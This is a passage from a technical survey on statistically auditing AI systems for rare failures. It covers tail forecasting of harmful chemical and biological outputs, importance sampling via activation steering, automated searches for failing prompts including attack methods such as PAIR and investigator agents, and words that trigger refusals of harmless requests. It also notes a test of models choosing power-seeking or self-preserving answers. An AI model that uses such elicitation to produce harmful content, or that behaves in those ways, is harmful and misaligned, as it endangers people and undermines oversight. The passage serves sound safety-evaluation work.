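For the dose assistant, B is 0.00036 and W is 0.00084. With 10,000 queries on 10,000 different questions, the standard error of the failure rate is 0.035 percentage points. With 1,000 questions run ten times each, it is 0.067 percentage points, the same as running about 2,700 different questions once each. This loss of precision follows the formula that Kaur applied to prompts written from one template, here with a correlation of 0.30 between repeats of the same question.

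The answer changes if new inputs are expensive, for example because a doctor has to write each question and work out the correct dose. If a new input costs c times as much as a run, the variance for a given total cost is lowest when

k = √(cW/B).

If a new question for the dose assistant costs ten times as much as a run, k is about 5.

The worst mistake is to count repeats as if they were different inputs. Suppose an auditor picks 100 random questions, runs each 100 times and gets 10,000 correct answers. If the auditor treats these as 10,000 independent queries, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.03%, a quarter of its actual value. But there is a 67% chance that none of the 100 questions is in pounds, and in that case no number of repeats will produce a failure. A bound that should be too low at most 5% of the time would therefore be too low 67% of the time. The 100 questions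 support only a bound of about 3%, the same as if the auditor had run each of them once. When some runs fail, the auditor can avoid the mistake by averaging the repeats of each input and treating each average as one data point.

The auditor still needs to repeat questions to learn how the failures are distributed. The dose assistant fails on 0.12% of questions because it fails often on a few of them. Another assistant might have the same overall rate because it fails 0.12% of the time on every question. An auditor who runs each question once cannot tell these systems apart, although only the first has a failure region that an engineer could repair.

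### Forecasting the worst inputs

Jones and colleagues also use the distribution of failure probabilities to forecast behaviour in deployment from test results. Their elicitation probability is the failure probability r(x), except that the "failure" can be any behaviour the tester chooses. The forecast takes five steps.

1. Draw m test queries from the distribution expected in use.
2. Measure the elicitation probability p of each.
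3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note S, the share of test queries that score at least as high, and fit the straight line ln S = aψ + b.
5. To forecast the highest probability among n queries, set S to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. (The paper prints this with the sign of b reversed.) Then convert the score back into a probability.

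Extreme value theory predicts the straight line because, for a wide class of distributions, ln S falls linearly in the upper tail as the score rises. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore shrinks −ln p by a constant factor. Suppose the line puts the highest probability at 0.1% for 100 queries and at 1% for 1,000. Then −ln p has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, a reduction of one third. After two more such reductions it is 2.05, so the forecast for 100,000 queries is a highest probability of 13%.

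The fitted tail also gives the share of queries whose probability of producing the behaviour exceeds a chosen threshold. If pᵢ is that probability for query i, the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when each runs once is 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), which the fitted tail gives as well. This chance can be high even when every pᵢ is low.

For the misuse tests, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, then compared the forecast with the highest probability in a separate set of that size. The tests covered two Claude models and the base models from which they were trained. For the probability of one specific harmful output, the forecasts were wrong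 by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with 250 for a baseline method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. They came within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so some of the misses must have been very large. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Low forecasts are the more dangerous error because they make a system look safer than it is.

The average error was much smaller, a factor of about 1.15, in a test of whether a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different system prompts. Probabilities in that test were larger, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale.

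None of these tests extrapolated by more than about three orders of magnitude, because the researchers needed real data to check the forecasts. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in use would mean extrapolating by six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far but have not shown it. Since the line is fitted to ten points, it also depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test.

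An auditor who sees only the model's outputs could not run most of the experiments, because the researchers calculated the probability of a particular text directly. That requires an interface that returns log-probabilities (the logarithms of the model's token probabilities) for text the auditor supplies. But they also ran a version that such an auditor could copy, sending each of 10,000 queries to Claude 3.5 Haiku 100 times, or in some cases 500, and counting the share of outputs that contained a keyword for the substance. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and were right 75% of the time about whether it would exceed 0.5. This version took at least a million outputs, though an auditor could avoid generating many of them by dropping a query as soon as it is clearly not among the worst.

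The method would fail on the dose assistant. A test of 1,000 questions contains about four in pounds. Every other question has a failure probability of zero and therefore a score of minus infinity, and the auditor cannot fit a line to ten scores if only four are finite. In a larger test with ten or more questions in pounds, the ten highest probabilities would all be 30%, and any slope in the line would come from sampling noise. The forecast works only if risk rises gradually from moderately bad inputs to the worst, so that the auditor can use the moderately bad ones to predict the worst.

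### Importance sampling

If a particular input fails once in 10,000 runs, an auditor who runs it 500 times will see no failure 95% of the time. Angell and colleagues estimate such probabilities with importance sampling. They draw outputs from an altered model that fails more often, then weight each output to correct for the alteration. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the original model gives output y to input x, q(y|x) the same probability for the altered model, and h(y) equal to 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if not. From k outputs of the altered model, the estimate is

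r̂(x) = (1/k) Σ [p(yᵢ|x)/q(yᵢ|x)]·h(yᵢ).

Suppose the original model gives a harmful output with probability 0.0001 and the altered model gives the same output with probability 0.05. Among 500 outputs of the altered model, about 25 will be harmful. Each has a weight of 0.0001/0.05 = 0.002, so the estimate is 25 × 0.002/500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's probability.

The altered model has to fail often but in the same ways as the original. If the original has a kind of failure that the altered model almost never produces, a small sample will probably miss it, and the estimate will be too low. Angell and colleagues make the altered model by activation steering. They record the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, take the difference between the two averages, and add a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes. To keep the outputs close to the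 original's, they mix the two models' token probabilities, or let the altered model write only the opening tokens and the original write the rest. They tune the steering strength, mixing proportion and switching point on a tenth of the requests, and use the same settings for the rest.

On the 313 harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 outputs mostly agreed with the shares of harmful outputs found in 10,000 ordinary runs. Across all the tests, which also covered flattery and made-up facts, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the comparison provides little evidence about the smallest probabilities. Ten harmful outputs in 10,000 runs give an exact 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%, and the researchers left out requests for which the ordinary runs found nothing. If a request produces a harmful output once in 100,000 runs, it enters the comparison only when one appears in the 10,000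 ordinary runs, and those runs then overstate its probability at least tenfold.

The estimates depended heavily on how a request was worded. The researchers had another model rewrite each request in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective. For one question put to Phi-4, rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015. The first figure is too small to check with any feasible number of ordinary runs, but the riskiest rewordings did produce harmful outputs sooner, as predicted. An auditor who measures one wording very precisely may therefore know little about the next user's wording, which is another reason to spend queries on new inputs.

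Angell and colleagues also predicted the highest probability among new requests, with good results. They randomly assigned 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to estimation and the other 70% to checking. Each original request had 25 rewordings, so nearly all the requests used for checking were rewordings of originals that had also been used for estimation.

An outsider can't use this method, because both the steering and the weights in the formula require access to the model's parameters. A version that needs only output probabilities and the ability to write the start of the model's answer may be possible, but the researchers leave that to future work. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, apply importance sampling to the inputs instead, and estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ with about 65,000 runs of very small models. They find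 promising inputs using the model's gradients (how its output scores respond to small changes in the input), which an outsider can't access either. They note that such a method will probably fail to give a positive estimate if the search finds no input that produces the behaviour.

### Correcting for the grader

An error-prone grader distorts all these estimates, and the distortion is worst when failures are rare. A grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it passes. If the true failure rate is r, the share of answers flagged is

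f = r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for r gives

r = (f + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists use the same correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for imperfect medical tests. If a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99 flags 2% of answers, the true failure rate is 0.01/0.89, or about 1.1%, and roughly half of the flags are false alarms.

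This correction depends on an accurate figure for specificity. If the grader's specificity is really 0.985, the same 2% means a true rate of 0.6%, and if it is 0.98, the true rate is zero. Measuring specificity that precisely takes many answers known to be correct, since a grader that passes 300 out of 300 could still have a specificity of 0.99. The same grader would flag 1.1% of the dose assistant's answers, when the true rate is 0.12%. With 2,500 queries, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.24 percentage points, twice the true rate, even if the auditor knows the grader's error rates exactly.

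Having an expert reread every flagged answer is usually better. If the grader flags 50 of 2,500 answers, the expert rereads those 50, finds that about 25 are real failures, and removes the false alarms without knowing the grader's specificity. The auditor then divides the number of confirmed failures by the grader's sensitivity to account for the failures it missed. Measuring sensitivity requires a set of known failures, since a random sample of unflagged answers would contain hardly any.

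Repeating an input doesn't remove a grader's errors. If the grader misreads a particular correct phrase as a wrong dose, it will do so each time the phrase appears, and 30 repeats will make a false counterexample look well confirmed. The formula doesn't correct this error, because it uses error rates averaged over many inputs.

When each request is repeated many times, even rare false alarms matter. Angell and colleagues ran each request 10,000 times in one test. If a judge raised a false alarm once in 10,000 outputs, it would flag at least one output for 63% of the requests even if no output was harmful. Only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B had any flagged output, which suggests that their judge did better than this. If the judge is equally accurate on every model, it raises a false alarm at most about once in 50,000 outputs. False alarms at that rate could account for nearly all of Olmo's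 figure but only a small part of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B.

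## Searching for counterexamples

For an outside auditor, the practical substitute for a counterexample query is a search that, unlike random sampling, uses earlier answers to choose the next input. A proposer, which can be a person or a program, suggests an input, the system answers, and a grader scores the answer. The proposer uses the score to pick the next input, and the loop repeats until a failure turns up or the budget runs out.

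Engineers who test aircraft and cars call the search for any failure "falsification". Corso and colleagues distinguish it from finding the most likely failure and from estimating how probable a failure is. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) describes falsification as an optimisation problem and lists common ways to solve it, including genetic algorithms, surrogate models, tree search and the cross-entropy method. Several of these methods now have versions for language models.

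### The score

If the grader reports only pass or fail, the proposer has almost no information to guide its search until the first failure. For example, an auditor may need about a trillion membership queries to find the failure in the system that fails on exactly one string of 40 binary digits. If the grader also reports how many digits match the failing string, the auditor can find it in at most 41 queries by sending any string, flipping its digits one at a time, and keeping each flip that raises the score.

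In vehicle testing, the score is often a "miss distance", such as how close two aircraft came to each other. *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, 2021) uses a miss distance to search for flight plans that make an aircraft's route-planning software produce a faulty path. In the standard form of its method, adaptive stress testing, a run that ends in a failure earns 0 and a run that ends without one earns −d, where d is the miss distance. Each earlier step earns ln p, where p is the step's probability, so a likely failure scores higher than one that requires a series of unlikely events.

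A graded score helps an auditor find failures with fewer queries only if the system's answers get gradually worse as the queries approach the failure region. The dose assistant's answers don't, because its doses are exactly right until the question switches to pounds. If the auditor scores each dose by how far it is from the correct one, the score is zero everywhere outside the failure region and can't be used to locate it.

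### Random mutation

The simplest proposer starts from a few ordinary inputs, changes one at random, sends the changed input to the model and keeps it if it scores at least as high as the original. Genetic algorithms also combine parts of two high-scoring inputs.

A program that replaces a random word of a ten-word question with a random word from a vocabulary of 50,000 has one chance in 500,000 of turning "kilograms" into "pounds". Drawing questions from real use works much better. If the program instead treats the question as a form with fields for medicine, weight and unit, and the unit can be kilograms, pounds or stones, one change in six produces a question in pounds. Most of the work is then in designing the form, because someone has to realise that the unit might matter.

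Mutation also gets stuck when a failure needs two changes at once and neither raises the score alone.

### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method adjusts a whole distribution of inputs instead of single ones.

1. Draw a batch of inputs from a probability distribution.
2. Send them to the system and score the answers.
3. Keep the few with the highest scores, known as the elite.
4. Refit the distribution to the elite and return to step 1.

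When the inputs are lists of numbers, such as the positions and speeds of other vehicles, the distribution can be normal, and refitting sets its mean and covariance to those of the elite. For the dose assistant, the distribution can be a table of how often each unit appears. Suppose the auditor starts with 10% of questions in pounds, sends 100 questions per round and keeps an elite of ten. About ten questions are in pounds, and three of them fail. Randomly chosen correct answers fill the other seven places, so about 35% of the elite is in pounds. The next round contains 35 questions in pounds and about ten failures, which fill the elite, so every question after that round is in pounds.

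The method breaks down if the first distribution rarely samples the region where the model fails. If the auditor starts with 0.4% of questions in pounds, as in real use, the first 100 questions have an 89% chance of producing no failure. The elite is then ten arbitrary questions, very probably none of them in pounds. If none are, the refitted table sets the share of pounds to zero, and no later question uses pounds. The auditor can prevent this by keeping a minimum share for every unit.

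Moss measured the same weakness on an artificial function with many local minima and one lowest point. He ran each search with 50 random seeds, allowing 100 evaluations per run. When the first distribution was centred about 71 units from the lowest point, the standard method's best input was on average 139 units away, so the search had moved in the wrong direction. A variant that fitted a surrogate to the earlier results, and used it to score extra candidates without evaluating the function, came within 18 units on average. It took about 12 seconds per search instead of 0.05, but the extra time would matter little to an auditor who pays for each query.

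### Bayesian optimisation with a Gaussian process

Bayesian optimisation keeps every result and uses a surrogate to decide where to look next. The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, which gives each untested input x a predicted score μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) that expresses how uncertain the prediction is. Both come from the assumption that similar inputs have similar scores. A common formula for the similarity of two inputs is

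k(x, x′) = s² exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2ℓ²)),

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between them, s² is the variance of the scores and ℓ controls how far the influence of one result extends. Near a tested input, the prediction stays close to the known score and σ is small. Far from all tested inputs, the prediction returns to the average and σ is large.

The upper-confidence rule sends the input with the highest value of

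μ(x) + βσ(x),

where β controls how much the search favours uncertain inputs. Suppose β is 2. An input with a predicted score of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.02 gets 0.34, while one with a prediction of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.15 gets 0.40. The search tries the second, adds the result to its data and refits the surrogate.

The loop can serve all three tasks that Corso and colleagues distinguish. The algorithm in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) returns the failures it found, the most likely of them, and an estimate of the failure probability. It needs the usage distribution for the last two.

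*Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of search with random search and with a new method, BasinLens. The paper tests world models, which predict the results of a series of actions and which robots can use for planning. In the main test, an agent pushes a block towards a goal, and the search chooses among 12,016 permitted set-ups. Each query ran one set-up with eight random seeds and averaged the four largest prediction errors, with a penalty if too little happened in the run. BasinLens uses the upper-confidence rule but also considers set-ups that differ from a high-scoring one in a single field, such as the agent's starting position. Each method had 64 queries and 64 restarts.

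| Search | Restarts that reached a score of 1.60 | Average over 16 thresholds | Mean best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.9% | 25.5% | 1.512 |
| Standard Gaussian process | 40.6% | 47.4% | 1.547 |
| BasinLens | 54.7% | 57.2% | 1.572 |

At the rate in the first row, random search would need roughly 440 queries to succeed as often as BasinLens did with 64. But the size of this advantage depends on the threshold. The mean best scores of BasinLens and random search differ by only 4%, and their success rates differ widely because the threshold, 1.60, is just above both means. The difference in success rates between BasinLens and the standard Gaussian-process search could be due to chance (p = 0.061), but the difference in their mean best scores probably isn't (p = 0.0027).

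The ranking of search methods also varied by task. On a grid of 431 combinations, where success meant finding one of the top 5%, random search succeeded in 82.8% of runs and BasinLens in 80.3%, while two variants of BasinLens reached 96%. When 5% of inputs count as successes, 32 random queries have an 81% chance of finding at least one, which leaves little room for a better search method to improve on random search. In four tests on Atari games, either random search or the standard upper-confidence search did best.

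For text, the weak point of a Gaussian process is its measure of similarity. A search can compare questions by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. Two questions that differ only in whether they use kilograms or pounds probably have nearly the same embedding. If the audited model answered the kilograms question correctly, the surrogate would confidently predict a correct answer to the pounds question, and an auditor following the upper-confidence rule would test other questions instead.

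### Tree search

Tree search suits inputs that a proposer can build in steps, such as a route made of waypoints, or derive from earlier inputs. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, use it to find questions with definite answers that a language model gets wrong. Each node of ProbeLLM's tree is a question already asked, stored with its reference answer, the model's answer and the verdict. To decide which question to develop, the program starts at the root and repeatedly moves from the current node u to the child v with the highest value of

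p̂(v) + β√(ln N(u)/N(v)).

Here N is the number of visits to a node, and p̂(v) is the share of failures among the questions derived from v. Suppose u has had 20 visits and β is 1. A child with 5 failures in 10 visits scores 1.05, and a child with no failures in 2 visits scores 1.22, so the program explores the less-visited child. If β is 0.5, the program returns to the child that has already produced failures.

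At the chosen node, another language model writes a new question and uses web search or Python code to work out the reference answer. The program sends the question to the audited model and updates the counts on every node along the path. Each answer only passes or fails, but the counts give a failure rate, which is a graded score for the branch.

The tree has two main branches, and the program uses the same rule to choose between them. In the Macro branch, the program groups the questions asked so far by topic, shows the question writer one from each group, and asks for something different. In the Micro branch, the writer makes small changes to an existing question, such as replacing a name. The search would keep finding versions of one failure if it used only the Micro branch, and using only the Macro branch would produce a collection of unrelated failures.

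Until the search finds a failure, every branch has a failure rate of zero, and the rule can only spread the queries evenly. ProbeLLM avoids this by starting from benchmark questions that the model has already answered wrongly. Huang and colleagues argue that the search converges on the best branch as the number of queries grows without limit, but they allowed only 100 queries per benchmark, and the argument offers little assurance for a search that short.

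Huang and colleagues tested 12 models on five benchmarks, for less than $0.10 per question. The models got between 31% and 90% of the generated questions wrong. On Llama-3.1-8B, the error rates were 71% to 90% with ProbeLLM, 38% to 67% with an earlier method called AutoDetect, and 35% to 46% with PAIR, a method for attacking models that they included only as a reference point. The comparison is biased towards ProbeLLM, because it started from known failures and the other two methods started from ordinary benchmark questions. The results also don't show how much the tree contributes, because neither of the other methods is ProbeLLM's question writer without the tree.

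### Language models as investigators

A language model can also direct the search. In AutoODD, Martin and colleagues give a model a description of the system and a list of categories, each with permitted keywords. The model picks one keyword from each category, and the program turns the combination into a test. A separate Gaussian process for each category records the results. In a fixed share of steps, such as one in ten, the program overrides the model and tests the combination most likely to fail according to the Gaussian processes.

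The first AutoODD experiment used an image classifier for digits in ten colours, 100 combinations in all. It created failures by leaving one digit, one colour or ten random combinations out of the training data. AutoODD found the missing digit or colour much faster than the random combinations, because the model directing the search could follow a pattern. The second experiment used the detector of intruding aircraft, with 1,440 combinations of time of day, cloud, background, season and weather. Overriding the search model's choice with the Gaussian processes' choice uncovered failures faster than overriding it with a random one. Without an override, the search found far fewer failures, since the model kept to familiar patterns and missed unrelated failures. Letting the model choose when to consult the Gaussian processes worked worse than either override, partly because the model sometimes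 repeated inputs.

A language model auditing the dose assistant would probably try pounds early, because confusion between pounds and kilograms is a well-known cause of medication errors. A mutation program does not draw on such information. But AutoODD can only combine categories that a human expert has listed, so it cannot find the failure unless the unit of weight is among them.

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) train the investigator in four stages instead of only instructing it.

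1. Send many ordinary prompts to the target model and record its responses.
2. Train the investigator to guess the prompt from the response.
3. Have it write several prompts for a desired response, and train it to prefer those that make the response more probable.
4. Repeat stage 3 with a penalty for prompts like those it has already found.

If the auditor has only a description of the behaviour, another model first writes a response that fits the description, and the investigator then looks for a prompt that produces that response.

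The fourth stage is needed because the third tends to produce investigators that rely on a single strategy. Some mainly learned to ask the target to repeat the desired text. In a test with 4,096 passages, the variety of the investigator's prompts, measured by entropy, fell from 0.90 after stage 2 to 0.40 after stage 3. It rose to 1.43 when Li and colleagues combined the investigators from four rounds.

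The investigator then looked for support for common misconceptions, using 3,600 descriptions, and for unusual behaviours listed in a psychiatric manual, using 3,804. It wrote 25 prompts for each description and kept the best. It succeeded in 85% of cases on the misconceptions and 81% on the behaviours. But an investigator that had completed only stage 2 reached 82% and 76% with the same number of tries, so the later stages added about four and five percentage points.

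The score in stage 3 is the probability that the target assigns to a particular response, and many interfaces don't reveal it. An outsider could instead train the investigator on an open model and try the resulting prompts on the audited system, but this works poorly when the two systems are very different. In a test where the target had to produce specified sentences, prompts trained on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded 98.8% of the time on that model and 75.8% on a larger Llama model, but only about 10% of the time on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

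### What a comparison of searches measures

Search results depend on the searcher as well as the system being tested. When Huang and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write ProbeLLM's questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 31% of them wrongly and GPT-5.2 answered 32% wrongly. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote the questions, the error rates were 56% for Gemini and 46% for GPT-5.2. The two models look about equally reliable on Claude's questions, but Gemini looks clearly worse on Llama's, even though Huang and colleagues conclude that the differences between target models stay consistent whichever model writes the questions. An auditor comparing two systems should therefore put the same questions to both, preferably questions that did not come from a search against either.

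The dependence on the searcher matters most when a search finds nothing. In the world-model test, set-ups with a score of at least 1.60 existed, yet BasinLens missed them in 45% of restarts and the standard Gaussian-process search missed them in 59%. Suppose an auditor initially thinks a system is as likely to have failures of this kind as not. If one BasinLens search then finds nothing, the probability that there are none rises only from 50% to 69%. This calculation uses the 45% miss rate from the test, but the auditor of a new system would not know the miss rate for that system.

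An auditor can estimate the miss rate by planting failures and counting how often the search finds them, as Martin and colleagues did with the missing digits and colours. An outsider can't alter the system under audit but can build a stand-in by adding a fault to an open model. The estimated miss rate will be too low if the planted failures are easier to find than real ones. The auditor can also set aside part of the budget for random queries. If those all pass, the rule of three still gives an upper bound on the failure rate, whereas passes on queries chosen by a search support no such bound without further assumptions.

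### False finds

Some of the counterexamples a search finds are not failures of the system, or are failures that don't matter. Proposers drift towards strange inputs because a plain failure score doesn't penalise them. Shi and colleagues allow only set-ups that the simulator accepts through its normal interface, but they point out that a valid input may still be uncommon. Li and colleagues penalise prompts to which the target model assigns low probability, which keeps the prompts readable. An auditor who has some idea of the usage distribution can add a likelihood term to the score, like the ln p in adaptive stress testing. Failures on artificial inputs may also be spurious. GPT-4o created the images for the aircraft experiment, so an unrealistic picture might explain a missed intruder.

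A question's reference answer can also be wrong. Five annotators checked a sample of ProbeLLM's questions and judged that 93.6% had a correct reference answer. If the other 6.4% are wrong, a model that answers those questions correctly will seem to fail. For the model and benchmark with the lowest error rate, 31%, this could account for a fifth of the failures. Wrong reference answers are therefore probably more common among the reported failures than in the sample as a whole. The search may add to the problem, since it generates variations on questions that the model seems to fail.

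A search is drawn to the grader's mistakes in the same way. Suppose the dose assistant's grader handles doses in milligrams correctly but misreads doses in millilitres, so it marks every correct answer in millilitres as a failure. A question in pounds, meanwhile, fails on only 30% of repeats. A search for the highest failure rate will settle on millilitres and may never get to pounds. In a random sample, the same fault would affect only the answers that happen to be in millilitres.

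A trained investigator can also learn what satisfies the grader. The prompts that asked the target to repeat a text made it produce the text, but they didn't show whether it would do so without being asked to. For the misconception that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, one reported success was a prompt that read like the opening of a horror story, which the target continued. This is weak evidence that the target would give a false answer to a sincere question. The same 8-billion-parameter Llama model was both target and verifier in these tests, and the training rewarded whatever the verifier accepted. The rates of 85% and 81% therefore probably include some answers that satisfied the verifier without showing the behaviour.

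A counterexample found by search needs the usual confirmation by fresh runs and a second grader that played no part in the search. A person should also check that the question makes sense and that the reference answer is right, ideally before seeing the system's answer. Shi and colleagues reran 24 set-ups that BasinLens had picked from a smaller grid. With 16 new random seeds, the average prediction error was 1.311, against 1.186 for the simulator's default set-up. The weaknesses were real, but the errors were only about 11% larger than in the default case.

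## From one counterexample to a failure region

A confirmed counterexample shows that the system fails on one input, but other users will phrase their questions differently. Suppose a parent writes to the dose assistant: "My daughter has had a fever since last night. She is four and weighs 35 pounds. She ate some toast this morning. How much paracetamol syrup should I give her?" The assistant gives a dose for a child of 35 kilograms, more than twice her weight. The auditor doesn't yet know whether the fever, the age, the toast, the syrup, the unit or some combination caused the error.

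### Reducing the question

Delta debugging shortens a failing input automatically. According to *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020), engineers first used it on Mozilla browser bug reports, which often included long web pages full of irrelevant material. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) uses delta debugging to remove unnecessary examples from prompts, and credits the standard algorithm to Zeller and Hildebrandt. In *DDOR* (2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues adapt it to find the words that make a language model refuse a harmless request.

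1. Divide the input into two blocks.
2. Remove one block at a time and send what is left.
3. If a shortened input still fails, keep it and divide it into one block fewer than before, but at least two.
4. If none of them fails, double the number of blocks.
5. Stop when each block is a single unit and removing any one of them stops the failure.

The algorithm deletes units of text, which are sentences at first and words once only one sentence remains. For example, it reduced "How do I kill a python process running in the background?" to "kill". The result is "1-minimal", which means removing any single unit stops the failure. It isn't necessarily the shortest failing input, because the algorithm doesn't try every combination of deletions.

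The parent's question shrinks to two sentences: "She is four and weighs 35 pounds. How much paracetamol syrup should I give her?" But the dose assistant gives the right dose on 70% of repeats, so a single run often makes a deleted sentence look necessary when it isn't. With one run per shortened question, the algorithm reaches these two sentences only 15% of the time. With up to nine runs, stopping at the first wrong dose, it succeeds 96% of the time and needs about 42 queries. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues limited the variation with greedy decoding, which can hide the failure and isn't available on every interface.

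Deletion can also change the correct answer. If the algorithm removes "pounds" from the question, the child "weighs 35", and no single dose is correct. A grader that still uses the original dose as the answer may record a failure. *AutoDiDact* (2026) points out that a test for failure may accept malformed inputs in this way. A language model can propose more sensible deletions, but this requires extra queries in every reduction.

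The words that remain don't yet define a failure region. When Zhou, Zhang and colleagues put a single refusal trigger into a new harmless request, it often didn't reliably cause a refusal, so they used two triggers per request. Even then, GPT-5 refused 73% of the requests built from one set of prompts, and Qwen3-30B refused 38%. They warn that a fragment may cause a refusal for a different reason than the full prompt does. Still, the fragment usually mattered, since rewording it alone cut refusals by 69% on average.

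### Changing one feature at a time

The shortened question still contains an age, a weight, a unit and a medicine. The auditor can replace each in turn, keep everything else fixed and run each version 30 times. The results might look like this:

| Change to the question | Wrong doses in 30 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Four years old becomes five | 8 |
| Paracetamol becomes ibuprofen | 10 |
| 35 pounds becomes 40 pounds | 9 |
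| 35 pounds becomes 15.9 kilograms | 0 |

If the version in kilograms also failed 30% of the time, the chance of 30 correct answers in a row would be about one in 44,000. The replacement has to describe the same child, because changing "35 pounds" to "35 kilograms" would change the child's weight as well as the unit.

If a failure needs several features at once, changing any of them stops it, so this method finds them all. It is less reliable when either of two features is enough to cause the failure. If a parent writes "35 pounds" in one sentence and "35 lb" in the next, replacing just one leaves the other to cause the failure, so neither seems to matter unless the auditor changes both together.

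### Testing the rule and its boundary

The auditor can now write down the rule that the assistant often gives a wrong dose when a question states the child's weight in pounds. To test it, the auditor writes new questions inside the region, with other medicines, ages and spellings such as "lbs". The auditor also writes questions just outside the region, which should be as similar as possible but not state the child's weight in pounds. For example, one might give the child's weight in kilograms and the mother's in pounds.

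A rival rule, that the assistant fails when the parent is American, may fit the known failures equally well. The two rules make different predictions about a question in American English that uses kilograms, and about one in British English that uses pounds. The dose assistant never fails on the question in kilograms and fails on 30% of repeats of the one in pounds, so a few dozen queries are enough to reject the rival rule.

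If 30 of 100 fresh questions inside the region fail and none of 100 outside it do, the rule passes the test. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate outside the region is about 3%, but it applies only to the kinds of questions the auditor thought to include.

When the boundary is a number, the auditor can find it by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. Suppose another assistant makes mistakes only above a certain weight in pounds. If there are 64 possible weights, six halvings locate the boundary. If every weight above the boundary fails on 30% of runs, running each tested weight 14 times keeps the risk of locating the wrong boundary below 5%. If the assistant fails in several separate ranges, halving finds the edge of only one.

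### Clusters and their descriptions

A search may return hundreds of failures, too many to reduce by hand. Slice discovery methods group them automatically. A typical method embeds each input, then clusters inputs that have nearby embeddings and similar errors. A person or a language model then describes each cluster. *Domino* (2022) counts a group as a slice only if the system does worse on it and its members have something recognisable in common.

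A description can meet the second requirement but not the first. Suppose 18 of 20 wrong doses came from questions that call the medicine acetaminophen, the American name for paracetamol. The description "questions about acetaminophen" then fits 90% of the cluster. But if only 10% of acetaminophen questions are in pounds, the assistant fails on just 3% of them. The description also leaves out parents who write "paracetamol" and use pounds. To notice either problem, the auditor needs questions the assistant answered correctly as well as those it got wrong.

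In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how well people describe such clusters. Fifteen participants looked at groups of images and described where an object detector did badly. Some groups came from two slice discovery algorithms, and others were random samples of the detector's errors. The researchers checked each of the 180 descriptions on up to 40 other images that matched it. Descriptions based on the algorithms' groups were more often correct. However, the number of images in a group that matched a description did not significantly predict whether the description was correct, and participants often described the same group differently. A study this small could miss a weak relationship, but a description that fits its cluster closely still needs to be tested on new data. *GH-ESD* (2025), another study of vision systems, treats each slice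 as a hypothesis to verify statistically.

The choice of embedding determines which clusters can appear. *FailureAtlas* (2025) notes that clusters often lack coherence because embeddings mix several properties. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 13 embedding models could match a question to the correct one of two answers that differed only in a number. One question asked who owns over 15% of a company, and the answers gave stakes of 20% and 5%. The correct answer's embedding was closer to the question's only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The tests used numbers in financial sentences, not units of weight, but an embedding that barely distinguishes 20% from 5% may also put pounds next to kilograms. Wrong doses would then cluster by medicine or symptom rather than by unit.

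A person can supply the distinction that the embedding misses. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, ask an annotator whether errors belong to the same slice, choosing the errors whose grouping is most uncertain. On several slices of a toxic-comment dataset, this method achieved competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available labels. But people had defined those slices beforehand, so the results are weaker evidence that the method can discover a pattern nobody suspects.

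Clusters can also be too narrow. *CB-SLICE* (2026) favours small, uniform slices because a broad region may hide several distinct faults. Such a method might split the wrong doses into separate clusters for "lb" and "pounds", and an engineer would see two faults where there is only one.

### Level-set estimation with ProEval

Level-set estimation tries to find every input whose failure score reaches a threshold λ. ProEval, by Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, does this with a Gaussian process, which some searches for a single worst input also use. Its main addition is learning its initial predictions from other models' scores on the same questions.

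Suppose N past models have answered M questions, with a score of 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The initial prediction μ(x) for a question is the share of past models that failed it. The covariance of two questions is

k(x, x′) = [1/(N − 1)] Σᵢ (yᵢ(x) − μ(x))(yᵢ(x′) − μ(x′)),

where yᵢ(x) is the score of model i on question x. It is positive if the same models tend to fail both questions. Once the system under audit has answered question x₁ with score y₁, the prediction for any question x becomes

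μ₁(x) = μ(x) + [k(x, x₁)/(k(x₁, x₁) + σ²)]·(y₁ − μ(x₁)),

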